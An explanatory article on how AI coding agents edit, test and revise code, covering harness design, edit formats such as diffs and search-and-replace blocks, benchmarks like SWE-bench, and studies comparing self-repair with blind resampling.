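# Coding tools that edit, test and revise: how they work and how reliable they make AI-written software

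## From writing code once to editing, testing and revising it

A coding agent is a language model that changes software in a loop. The model proposes a change, ordinary software around it writes the change into the project's files and runs a check, and the model sees the result and revises. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. They can fix bugs, add features and reorganise old code with little human help, and programmers now give them a large part of their daily work. How reliable the code is depends partly on the model and partly on the loop.

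### What the tools work on

Programmers keep a project in a repository, which is a folder of files together with a record of every change made to them. Most of the files hold the program itself. Others hold tests, which are small programs that run a piece of the project's code and compare the result with the expected one. Together, the tests make up the test suite. A suite may contain a handful of tests or tens of thousands, but it covers only the cases somebody thought to test.

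A diff describes a change to text by listing the lines to remove and the lines to add. Changes to a shared project often begin with an issue, a written bug report or feature request. Someone edits a copy of the code and submits the result as a pull request. The project's maintainers, the people responsible for it, then read the diff, may ask for corrections, and merge or reject the change.

Early language models wrote code once from a description, and nobody ran it before judging the result. With this approach, called one-shot generation, a misspelt function name stays in the answer even though running the code would expose it within a second. An edit loop lets the model revise its code after writing it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, reduce the usual loop for bug fixing to four steps: inspect the code, propose a patch, run tests, and revise.

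### One bug, followed through the loop

Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug in how it checked usernames. It used a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern ended in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of the text and just before a final line break, so Django accepted usernames that ended with a line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the issue and the human fix. The fix replaces `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end of the text. It changes both places where the pattern appeared, the check for ASCII usernames and the one for Unicode usernames.

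The bug and the fix are real; the following run is an illustration of how an agent might get there. The agent reads the issue, searches the repository for "UsernameValidator" and opens the file where the name turns up. Then it proposes a change:

```diff
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
```

The line marked with a plus sign replaces the line marked with a minus sign. The old line occurs twice in the file, so an edit that quotes only that line doesn't specify which copy to change.

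Once the change is in the file, the agent writes a test that gives the name "alice" plus a line break to both validators and checks that each rejects it. The agent runs the test, and it fails with the message "ValidationError not raised" at the line that tried the Unicode validator, because the agent has fixed only one of the two classes. The agent makes the same change in the second class and runs the new test again, along with the older username tests. They all pass, and the agent stops.

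In one-shot generation, the half-finished fix would have been the final answer. The loop caught the mistake only because the agent's test covered both classes. If the agent had tested only the class it edited, the first run would have passed and the agent would have stopped with half the bug still in place. So feedback helps only with mistakes the check can detect, and here the agent chose the check itself.

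### The model and the harness

In that run, the language model only took in text and produced text. A model cannot open a file or start a program itself. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does these things. It supplies the model's tools, applies its edits and returns results to it.

To run a test, for example, the model writes a command. The harness executes it in a shell (the text interface to the operating system) on a machine that has the project's dependencies installed, and collects whatever the command prints, including test results, error messages and the sequence of function calls that led to a crash. It adds that output to the text the model receives on its next turn, and the model then either revises the patch or submits it. The harness also has to work within the limit on how much text a model can take in at once, because long test logs use up that space.

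Some loops of this kind follow a fixed script, which always shows the model the same files, runs the tests, and sends back the error a set number of times. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts these scripts with coding agents, where the model explores the repository on its own and can build the code, read compiler errors and check that the program behaves as expected. The agent decides at each step whether to read, search, edit, run code or stop. That freedom is useful in a large repository, where nobody knows in advance which files matter, but it isn't essential. Lin and colleagues point to Agentless, which locates the fault and then repairs it in a fixed sequence, without repeated test runs, and still achieved competitive results on a standard benchmark.

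Every loop also needs a stopping rule. Usually the loop stops when the model's output indicates that the task is finished, and the harness enforces a limit on time or cost in case that never happens. Sun and colleagues gave an agent 20 minutes for one kind of task and 30 for another, and counted a timeout as a failure.

A test score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. A weak harness can lower a strong model's score by hiding the file it needs or garbling its edits. Lin and colleagues specify both, using "Claude Code" to mean version 1.0.16 of that harness running the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many published comparisons are less specific, so readers can't always tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or a better harness.

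### From single functions to whole repositories

The benchmarks of the early 2020s suited one-shot generation. HumanEval, which Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2021, consists of 164 short Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do, and a few tests decide whether the answer works. The standard score is pass@1, the chance that a single answer passes the tests, averaged over all the problems. It is one case of a more general measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes. To estimate it, testers draw n answers to a problem, count the c answers that pass, and compute

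pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that all k answers, picked at random from the n, are failures. When k is 1 the formula shrinks to c/n. Suppose 3 answers out of 10 pass: pass@1 is then 30%, while pass@5 is about 92%. The gap matters in practice. Chen and colleagues' model (also named Codex, though it was a model and not today's agent) solved about 29% of HumanEval with one answer per problem and about 70% with a hundred, but somebody with a hundred candidate programs and no trustworthy tests still has to work out which one to keep.

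Writing one function from a clear description is a small part of a programmer's job. In 2023 a group led from Princeton University released SWE-bench, a benchmark closer to the rest of that job. Each task comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python repositories, paired with the pull request that resolved it. The agent gets the issue's text and the repository as it stood before the fix, and must produce a patch. The scoring program applies the patch to a clean copy and runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passed before the fix and must still pass, which guards against regressions (changes that break something that used to work). A patch counts only if every test in both sets passes. If the tests for the username bug cover both validators, an agent that repairs only one of them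 scores zero.

An agent's resolve rate is the share of tasks it completes in this way. If the agent submits one patch per task, the resolve rate is also the pass@1 of the whole system, model and harness together. The "one" counts submissions, and the agent may have edited the code and run its own tests many times before submitting. A pass@1 from SWE-bench therefore measures something rather different from a pass@1 from HumanEval.

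The tools developed alongside the benchmarks. Aider, an open-source program by Paul Gauthier, appeared in 2023. It let programmers talk to a model in a terminal and wrote the model's edits directly into the local repository. SWE-agent followed in 2024, from researchers who had also worked on SWE-bench. Its search, viewing and editing commands were designed for a language model instead of a human user. Also in 2024, OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and published 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Claude Code and the Codex command-line agent brought the loop of editing, testing and revising to a mass market in 2025. By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, and OpenAI had stopped reporting its own scores because some tests were faulty and solutions had leaked into the models' training data.

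Surveys suggest that nearly all professional developers now use these agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of the more than 15,000 professional developers it surveyed between May and July 2026 used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) gives developers' average estimates from the same survey of how their previous month's code was written, with about 47% written outright by agents, 38% by developers with some AI help and 27% by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because people chose from ranges.) These are self-reports, and JetBrains sells its own coding tools. The companies that build the models give higher figures. Sun and colleagues write that agents generate 75% of Google's new code, but Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*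 (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke in April 2026 of code that AI generates and engineers approve, which need not involve an agent. The highest figure comes from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), the prospectus states that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September, and that average daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. The prospectus does not define a contribution or state how much of the code went into use without human changes.

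### Five meanings of "reliable"

These figures all measure volume. A developer who lets an agent write half the code presumably finds it reliable in some sense, but "reliable" can mean at least five different things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim about an edit is that it applies, meaning that the harness found the right place in the file and made the change the model specified. An edit can apply even if the program no longer starts afterward.

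A second meaning is that the tests pass. Visible tests are those the agent can run or read while it works, including any it wrote itself. SWE-bench judges the finished patch by held-out tests, which the agent never sees. Passing held-out tests is stronger evidence than passing visible ones, since the agent can't shape its patch around them.

A program's behaviour is right if it does what the person wanted, including in cases that no test covers. A patch that made both validators reject only the exact text "alice" plus a line break would pass the test in the illustration without fixing the bug. A wrong patch that passes the available check is a false pass. A test can also wrongly fail a correct patch if it accepts only one particular solution.

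A patch that behaves correctly may still not get merged. Suppose the agent had left both patterns alone and added a separate check for line breaks to every page where users can type a username. With enough care, that could work. But a Django maintainer would very likely send it back and ask for the one-line change in each class, because maintainers also judge whether a patch fits the project's conventions, whether it changes more than it needs to, and whether the next person will understand it.

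The last meaning is that the code stays safe and maintainable after the merge. This is the hardest to measure because much of the evidence appears months later. Ordinary tests mostly cover the uses the programmer had in mind, so code can pass all of them and still let an attacker in. Maintainability problems show up only when someone has to change the code again. For example, Django's username rule was written in two places, so anyone who edited one had to know about the other.

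## How a proposed change is written and applied to files

To fix Django's username check, the agent had to get a new line into the right place in a file. The model describes the change in text for the harness to apply, and the notation for that description is the edit format. Here is a shortened version of the Django file, with line numbers for reference:

```
 1  import re
 2  from django.core import validators
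 3
 4  class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
 5      regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
 6      flags = re.ASCII
 7
 8  class UnicodeUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
 9      regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
10      flags = 0
```

### One edit in four notations

Suppose the agent needs to replace `$` with `\Z` on line 5. The most direct way is for the model to write out the whole file again with that line changed. The harness can then overwrite the old version without having to locate the line. But the model writes ten lines to change one, and in a file of 2,000 lines it would have to copy 1,999 of them correctly.

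A unified diff, the format in which the version-control program Git displays changes, contains only the changed lines and a few of their neighbours:

```diff
--- a/validators.py
+++ b/validators.py
@@ -4,3 +4,3 @@
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
     flags = re.ASCII
```

The numbers between the `@@` signs mean that three lines starting at line 4 of the old file become three lines starting at line 4 of the new one. The lines without a plus or minus are context. Git normally shows three lines of context on each side, but one is enough here.

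A search-and-replace block has no line numbers. The model quotes some existing lines, the search text, and then writes what should stand in their place:

```
validators.py
<<<<<<< SEARCH
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
=======
class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
>>>>>>> REPLACE
```

Aider uses blocks like this one. Claude Code's editing tool takes the same two pieces of text as separate fields, and Meta chose search-and-replace for its repair agent.

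OpenAI's models use a format called apply_patch:

```
*** Begin Patch
*** Update File: validators.py
@@
 class ASCIIUsernameValidator(validators.RegexValidator):
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
*** End Patch
```

A V4A patch looks like a unified diff but has no line numbers after the `@@`. The harness finds where to make the change by searching for the context and deleted lines, much as it would with a search-and-replace block. One patch can cover several files, and the grammar in *The V4A Diff Format* (2026) also lets it add, delete or rename them.

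### How the harness finds the place

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *To Diff or Not to Diff?*, define an edit format as a pair of functions. Diff takes the original code C and the target code C′ and produces a description of the change. Patch takes C and the description and produces new code. The two must satisfy

Patch(C, Diff(C, C′)) = C′

for any C and C′. Whole-file output is the trivial case, where the description is simply C′ and Patch hands it back. Search-and-replace blocks don't quite meet the condition. If the file itself contains a line such as `=======`, the harness can't tell where the search text ends.

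The condition also covers only descriptions that a program has computed from both versions of the code. A model has no finished C′ to compare with. It writes the description straight from the request and the old code, so it may quote a line that isn't there, and the harness has to cope with that. For formats that locate an edit by its content, the usual procedure is roughly this:

```python
def apply_edit(text, search, replacement):
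    for find in (exact_matches, matches_ignoring_whitespace):
        places = find(text, search)
        if len(places) == 1:
            start, end = places[0]
            return text[:start] + replacement + text[end:]
        if len(places) > 1:
            return failure("search text found more than once")
    return failure("search text not found")
```

The harness first looks for the search text character by character. If it finds exactly one match, it swaps in the replacement. If it finds none, it looks again while ignoring differences in spaces, tabs and blank lines. In the Django file, a search for the `regex` line alone finds lines 5 and 9, so the harness refuses the edit. If the search text also includes the class line above it, there is only one match.

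Some harnesses go further and accept text that is merely similar. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) makes nine passes, but still refuses an edit that fits more than one place. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which the harness refuses an edit unless the best match scores at least 0.90 for similarity and beats the runner-up by at least 0.20.

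Refusing an edit is useful only if the tool reports the failure to the model. OpenCode, a popular open-source agent, has reported the two errors as "oldString not found in content" and "Found multiple matches for oldString", according to *AT-AT* (2026). OpenAI's developer guide *Apply Patch* advises returning the status "failed" with a short explanation, so that the model can read the file again or try a simpler change. The failed attempt uses a turn and some text but leaves the file unchanged.

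### Which notations a model can write

All four notations can express the username fix, but a model may find some much harder to write than others. To test this, Cheng and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on each format. They then averaged each copy's pass@1 scores on four sets of Python editing problems. One set allows two attempts, which they counted as separate scores.

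| Edit format | How the harness finds the place | Average pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | Replaces everything | 57.1 |
| Minimal diff with line numbers | Line numbers | 14.1 |
| Minimal diff, input lines numbered | Line numbers | 31.1 |
| Standard unified diff | Line numbers | 33.2 |
| Standard unified diff, input lines numbered | Line numbers | 37.7 |
| Minimal content-located diff | Shortest unique search text | 45.7 |
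| Content-located diff | Search text with at least three lines of context | 54.4 |
| Function-level diff | Text of the whole function | 57.3 |

Before this training, the model scored 48.7% by writing whole files, so training it to write line-numbered diffs made it worse at editing.

Line numbers are hard for a model to get right because it writes from left to right, a few characters at a time, and has no line counter. In the header `@@ -4,3 +4,3 @@`, it must write two positions and two lengths before it has written the lines they count. Numbering the input helps with the positions, but the scores stayed low. The test was also harsher than ordinary use because the researchers' patching program relied on the line numbers without checking them against the context. Standard patching tools do make this check, and can reject a misplaced change or move it to where the context fits.

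The layout of a diff also causes trouble. Cheng and colleagues tested a format that kept the interleaved plus, minus and context lines but located the edit by its content instead of by line numbers, and the average was 45.1%. Writing the full old block and then the full new block raised the average to 54.4%, and a search-and-replace version reached 55.9%. Dropping line numbers therefore gained about 12 points over the standard diff, and separating old code from new gained about 9 more.

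Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to fragmented code. Models learn from complete, well-formed code, but a piece of a diff may start halfway through one loop and end halfway through the next. Their function-level format, which makes the model rewrite the whole function around a change, matched the performance of whole-file rewriting. Edits that fail to apply also contribute to the gap. They were common only in the content-located format, because the model tended to quote too little text for a unique match. Quoting a whole function mostly removes that problem, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from more natural code and how much from longer search text.

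Longer search text is more expensive and takes longer to generate, because companies charge for model output by the token, a word or a piece of one, and users wait for each token to appear. For short code, a diff can be longer than the file because it contains both the old lines and the new. In the main training set, the function-level diff was shorter than the whole file for only 19% of examples. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained the model on the shorter version of each answer, so that it learned to choose between the two formats. On 80 problems with more than 300 tokens of input code, the adaptive model with function-level diffs averaged 482 tokens with a pass@1 of 40.7%, compared with 648 tokens and 39.8% for whole-file output.

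GPT-5 did not reliably make this choice from instructions alone. Given a description of a similar block-level format and one example, it picked the shorter option 57% of the time, compared with 91% for the small trained model. *SWE-Edit* (2026) also treats the choice as something for a model to learn, on the grounds that search-and-replace suits local changes and a full rewrite suits heavy restructuring.

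### When an edit misses

Sweep, which makes a coding agent for JetBrains' programming editors, published its production figures in *Decreasing agentic code editing failures with output normalization*. About 13% of its search-and-replace calls failed, while tools for reading and searching files failed less than 1% of the time. In 77% of the failed edits, the search text wasn't in the file.

Some of those mismatches occurred because the model reproduced the code incorrectly, but many were caused by spaces on blank lines. Claude tended to add these spaces, and the JetBrains editor deleted them whenever it saved the file. When the model later quoted its code with the spaces included, the search failed. Sweep began stripping the spaces from the code before it went into the file, and also from the conversation history given to the model. The failure rate fell from 13% to 8%.

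Ignoring whitespace during the search helps only when a whitespace mismatch caused the failure. *Hashline vs Replace*, by a developer who writes as nwyin, examined 20 failed edits from three models. About eleven quoted code that didn't exist, about eight had line numbers copied into the search text, and one had a stray space at the end of a line. The looser matching made no difference in those failures or in 114 successful edits. Each run was a single attempt at a fresh task, which probably explains why none had the problem Sweep had, where an editor changed the file without the model knowing.

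A search-and-replace edit can fail even when the model copies the search text perfectly, because that text may occur more than once in the file. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 known correct edits into search-and-replace blocks by program, and 11 failed to apply, all for this reason. The safe response is to refuse the edit, as in the procedure above. A harness that takes the first match instead would change the ASCII validator when the model meant the Unicode one, and would report success.

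Althoubi measured how often such silent errors happen. He took 640 edits to 224 Python files, fixed the correct results in advance, then shifted lines or changed the indentation in the files. When an edit's target was given as a range of lines and the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of the files were corrupted with no error message. Exact search-and-replace never changed the wrong place when the harness refused ambiguous matches, but it did about 2% of the time when the harness took the first match. Matching by similarity put 2.3% of single edits in the wrong place. That rose to 39% when a change had several parts, each with less text to identify it.

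Althoubi's stricter rule cut silent errors to one in 8,320 trials, but it applied only 51% of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for loose matching. He generated the disturbances with a program, so the percentages show how the formats perform under stress, not how often agents corrupt files in practice. Still, a refused edit means another try, while a misplaced one may stay in the code until somebody notices.

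Part of an edit can also fail. OpenAI's guide shows a model renaming a function from `fib` to `fibonacci`, which requires changes to the file that defines it and a file that imports it. If the first change succeeds and the second fails, the program tries to import a function that no longer exists. According to the guide, developers can either undo everything when any part fails or report success or failure for each file. With the second option, the project stays broken until the model makes the remaining change. Running the program would reveal the broken import, but not a half-finished change like the first attempt at the username fix.

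### When the user edits the same code

Files can change during a task because the user is working on them too. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) analysed recorded sessions with coding agents and found changes attributed to the user in 59% of them. A harness can block edits based on an outdated version of a file. The terminal agent with the nine matching passes, for example, records when the model read each file and rejects edits to any file that has changed since. But the model may reread the file and still not understand how the change affects its task.

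To test that, Tan and colleagues gave nine models 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and changed the code while they worked. A separate agent had prepared small, plausible edits, about seven lines on average, that conflicted with the correct fix. The researchers checked that the edits didn't solve the tasks and that the official fixes failed with the edits in place. When a model reached the relevant code, the test program tried up to three times to insert the edit and sent a message presenting it as the user's work.

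The resolve rate fell by 7.7 percentage points on average. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Edits that didn't conflict with the task changed the average by only 0.1 points across seven of the models, so interruption alone doesn't explain the drop. Some runs failed on tasks that the same model had solved undisturbed, and in 63.3% of those runs the agent left the conflicting code in place.

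Keeping the user's code may be reasonable, since a person who edits a file during a task may want the edit to stay. The benchmark counts it as a failure because the result no longer does what the issue asked. A careful agent might point out the conflict and ask the user what to do, but the score depends only on the tests. The strongest models also lost points on longer work. On 25 tasks from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 10 points and GPT 5.5 lost 8, though these figures are rough because there were so few tasks.

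### How much the format still matters

In February 2026 the security researcher Can Bölük, in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*, argued that programmers often blame the model for failures that belong to the edit tool. He maintains an open-source harness and had designed a new format for it, which he calls hashline. When the model reads a file, each line arrives with its number and a short code computed from its content:

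```
5:a3|    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
```

The model can then identify the line to replace as `5:a3` instead of quoting it. If the line has changed since the model read it, the code `a3` will almost certainly no longer match, and the harness rejects the edit.

Bölük put small bugs into files from React, a JavaScript library, and described each one in plain English. He gave 16 models 180 of these bugs to fix, three times each, with three edit tools: a patch format, search-and-replace, and hashline. Nearly every model did worst with the patch format, and most did at least as well with hashline as with search-and-replace. Grok Code Fast 1 improved most, solving 6.7% of the tasks with patches and 68.3% with hashline. On this evidence, an edit format that doesn't suit a model can make it fail nearly all the tasks it could otherwise solve.

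When nwyin tried to reproduce hashline's advantage over search-and-replace, neither format clearly won. The test covered three models and 20 tasks in each of three languages. In Python, Gemini 3 Flash scored 95% with search-and-replace and 70% with hashline, but in TypeScript it scored 80% and 85%. In six of the nine comparisons, the formats differed by at most one task, or five percentage points. The hashline results also came from earlier runs. Scores varied more between models than between formats. With search-and-replace, Gemini scored at least 80% in every language, while GPT-4.1 mini scored between 45% and 75%.

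The two tests conflict less than they seem to, because nwyin didn't try the patch format, which produced Bölük's most dramatic results. Together they suggest that an unfamiliar format can severely hurt a model's performance, while the choice between two formats it can handle makes little difference. Results for larger models also support this. In *Cascaded Code Editing* (2026), DeepSeek's V3 and R1 did about equally well with whole files and search-and-replace, and lost only 2.2 and 4.0 points with unified diffs. The small model in Cheng and colleagues' experiment lost 24 points, though the tasks and patching programs differed.

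Model makers have also reduced the problem by training models on particular formats. OpenAI's guide, whose examples use GPT-6 Astra, is written for a model that can already write apply_patch operations. Sweep reports that GPT-5 works best with that format and Claude models work best with search-and-replace. The format is therefore unlikely to decide whether a strong current model succeeds at a task, as long as the harness uses that model's usual format. It matters more when someone puts a small model, or one company's model, into a harness built around a different model's format.

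Even when accuracy is no longer at stake, the format affects speed and cost. GitHub Copilot's inline suggestions, which appear while a programmer types, have to arrive quickly. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model trained to write very short patches:

```
/path/to/validators.py:5
-    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+$'
+    regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'
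```

This format uses line numbers, but with safeguards. The model sees numbered input, and every patch must begin by deleting an existing line. To insert code, the model deletes a neighbouring line and writes it back with the addition. Microsoft found in early experiments that this rule reduced off-by-one errors in line numbers. A patch is invalid if its first deleted line doesn't match the line at that number, so a wrong number can be caught. The number also identifies which of two identical lines the model means.

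In a randomised trial, Microsoft compared the first version of the new system with its older one, which used separate models and rewrote a window of several lines for each nearby edit. The new system produced 59% less output and showed suggestions 7% sooner. It also made fewer model calls and used shorter prompts, so these improvements can't all be attributed to the format. The number of suggestions programmers accepted did not change significantly.

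## What error messages add to a second attempt

In the username example, the message "ValidationError not raised" pointed to the line that tried the Unicode validator, and the agent's next change fixed the bug. The message may have helped, but a model's output is partly random, so a second attempt can also succeed by chance. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) raised this objection to early reports of models debugging their own code in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. They argued that because every repair uses another call to the model, repairs should be compared with the same number of fresh attempts.

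Short, self-contained programs like those in HumanEval make the comparison easy, because the model can discard an answer and start again at little cost.

### Two ways to use a second attempt

In self-repair, the model sees its failed program, usually with the error, and writes a new version:

```python
def self_repair(task, tests, max_attempts):
    program = model(task)
    for _ in range(max_attempts - 1):
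        error = run(program, tests)
        if error is None:
            break
        program = model(task, program, error)
    return program
```

Blind resampling uses the same loop but calls `model(task)` again, so the prompt includes neither the failed program nor the error message. Any difference in results between the two methods comes from that added information.

Olausson and colleagues used a branching version. The model writes n initial programs, and for each one that fails, it writes m explanations, each with a repair. This produces up to n + nm programs, so they compared the result with n + nm programs written from scratch.

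### What retrying achieves on its own

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, and the tests accept every correct program and reject every wrong one. (If the tests let some wrong programs through, more attempts also mean more chances of a false pass.) All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.5, five attempts succeed about 97% of the time, without any feedback.

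Repeated attempts help less than this on real benchmarks because the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose p is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, so the average is still 0.5. Five attempts solve almost all the easy tasks but only 41% (1 − 0.9^5) of the hard ones, for a total of about 70%.

The gains also shrink quickly with each attempt. In this example, the share of solved tasks goes from 50% to 59%, 64%, 67% and 70% over five attempts. Nine out of ten tasks that fail the first time are hard, so a second attempt at the failures works only 18% of the time. If a study of self-repair finds most of its gains in the first round or two, the reason may therefore be only that the easy tasks are running out.

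The formula assumes that attempts differ. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so a retry without feedback returns essentially the same program.

Olausson and colleagues found that self-repair had only a small advantage over fresh attempts, and sometimes none. On 300 programming challenges from the APPS collection, repair with GPT-4 worked best when it started from many programs. Ten first programs with one repair each gave a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs, while two first programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the rate of 22 fresh programs. Starting with more programs makes it more likely that one is close enough to correct for a repair to work.

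### Large gains over a single attempt

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models newer than GPT-4, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, on HumanEval and on 257 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Each model had up to five attempts at temperature 0, and after each failure it received its program and the error message. The retries raised every model's score, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 63.8% to 93.8% on MBPP.

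Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest HumanEval gain, from 73.2% to 90.2%. The model mixed its reasoning into its answers, and the test program sometimes failed to extract the code on the first try, so part of the gain had little to do with debugging.

Across the models, 76% to 95% of the gain came in the first two repair rounds. At temperature 0, retrying with the same prompt would have produced the same program, so the gain came from changing the prompt. The error message itself may not have been responsible, though, because any change to a prompt can lead to a different program.

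The same tests produced the error messages and determined the score. A message that shows the expected output can reveal a detail missing from the problem description, or even an answer the model could copy into its program. Arimbur's gains therefore show how often models can satisfy tests whose failures they have seen, but are weaker evidence that the programs would pass unseen tests.

Some errors were much easier to repair than others. On HumanEval, models eventually fixed about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave the wrong answer. When a program gives a wrong answer, the model has to find the faulty step in its own logic, whereas an undefined-name error practically identifies the mistake.

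Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, found a similar pattern on 32 hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. They counted an error as fixed if the next attempt passed more tests. By that generous standard, models fixed 15 of 17 compilation errors in Java, about a third of wrong answers and about a fifth of programs that ran too slowly. Feedback therefore worked best on the rarest errors, since wrong answers and slow programs made up about 95% of the failures.

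The two reasoning models that Zhang and Kothari tested, which work through a problem before answering, kept improving over as many as ten attempts, while the other two models mostly levelled off after one or two. But they had picked these problems because models often failed them the first time, and they had no comparison group of models that tried again without seeing the error messages. Some of the improvement would probably have happened without that feedback.

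### Retrying without the failed program

In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) borrowed the idea of a placebo to test retries. He gave three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 378 Python problems and allowed up to eight retries after a failure, all at temperature 0.8. The first group of retries gave the model no information about its failed attempt. The second showed it the failed program and said only that it was incorrect. The third added the real test output (the failing input, the expected value and the actual value), and the fourth also asked the model to diagnose the fault before rewriting. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

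| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Program and bare notice | Program and test output | Test output and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

Blind resampling raised the smallest model's score by 18.3 points over its first attempt, compared with 12.2 points for real feedback. Blind resampling also did best at 3B, but at 7B the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The test output had no measurable advantage over the bare notice at any size, even though Verma took it from the same tests that decided the score.

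He attributes the harm to anchoring, the tendency to reproduce the failed program. When the prompt contained the previous attempt, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. A small edit is enough to fix a small bug, but if the whole approach is wrong, the model does better to start again, as it has to in a blind retry.

Longer prompts don't seem to explain the result, since Verma added solved examples from other tasks to the first prompt and found no significant effect. Asking the model for a diagnosis reduced the near-copies by roughly a third. With the 1.5B model, though, this approach solved fewer problems than blind resampling and used 345,000 output tokens, compared with 63,000.

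A second family of models, DeepSeek-Coder, showed the same harm. Across six configurations, the penalty for seeing the failed program was larger when the model's first attempts were worse, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that anchoring does more harm when the first attempt is bad. Part of that correlation arises because a weaker model fails more tasks at first, so more of its retries can be harmed. Dividing the penalty by the share of tasks that failed at first gives 14% to 18% for the four weakest configurations, about 11% for the 6.7B DeepSeek model and about 7% for the 7B Qwen model. The harm therefore shrinks in better models, but less steeply than the raw penalty does.

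Error details may still help a second attempt. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases where eight earlier attempts had all failed, and scored the results partly with tests that never appeared in the prompt. Four blind retries solved 26 cases. Showing the failed program alone solved 8, and adding generic filler text raised that to 11. Adding facts from the test run instead of filler raised it to 26. The facts made up for the harm of showing the code but gave no advantage over starting afresh. This result is fragile, because the facts did worse than the filler in a small separate sample.

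### Why the studies disagree

Two groups at Meta ran equal-budget comparisons on larger models, reported in *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) and *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?* (Zheng, Decugis and colleagues, 2024). Both groups used CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, and let a model write three programs and submit one. Feedback came from the example tests in each problem, and scores came from private tests. The table shows their results alongside those of the two 2026 studies. The percentages are comparable only within a row.

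| Study | Model | Attempts | Blind resampling (%) | With feedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9 | 74.9 | 68.8 |
| Verma | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 9 | 82.0 | 81.0 |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 79.9 | 76.8 |
| Arimbur | Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 90.9 | 93.3 |
| Gehring and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 26.2 | 27.4 |
| Gehring and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, trained on feedback | 3 | 30.3 | 40.1 |
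| Gehring and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | 25.3 | 24.3 |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4o | 3 | 27.6 | 23.1 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 32.9 | 35.4 |

Much of the disagreement disappears when the baseline is the same. In Arimbur's main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B gained 10.4 points over its first attempt, but only 2.4 points (four problems) over blind resampling. Even that difference may be noise, because when he repeated the experiment with the same model and prompt, the score after two repairs was 87.8% instead of 90.9%.

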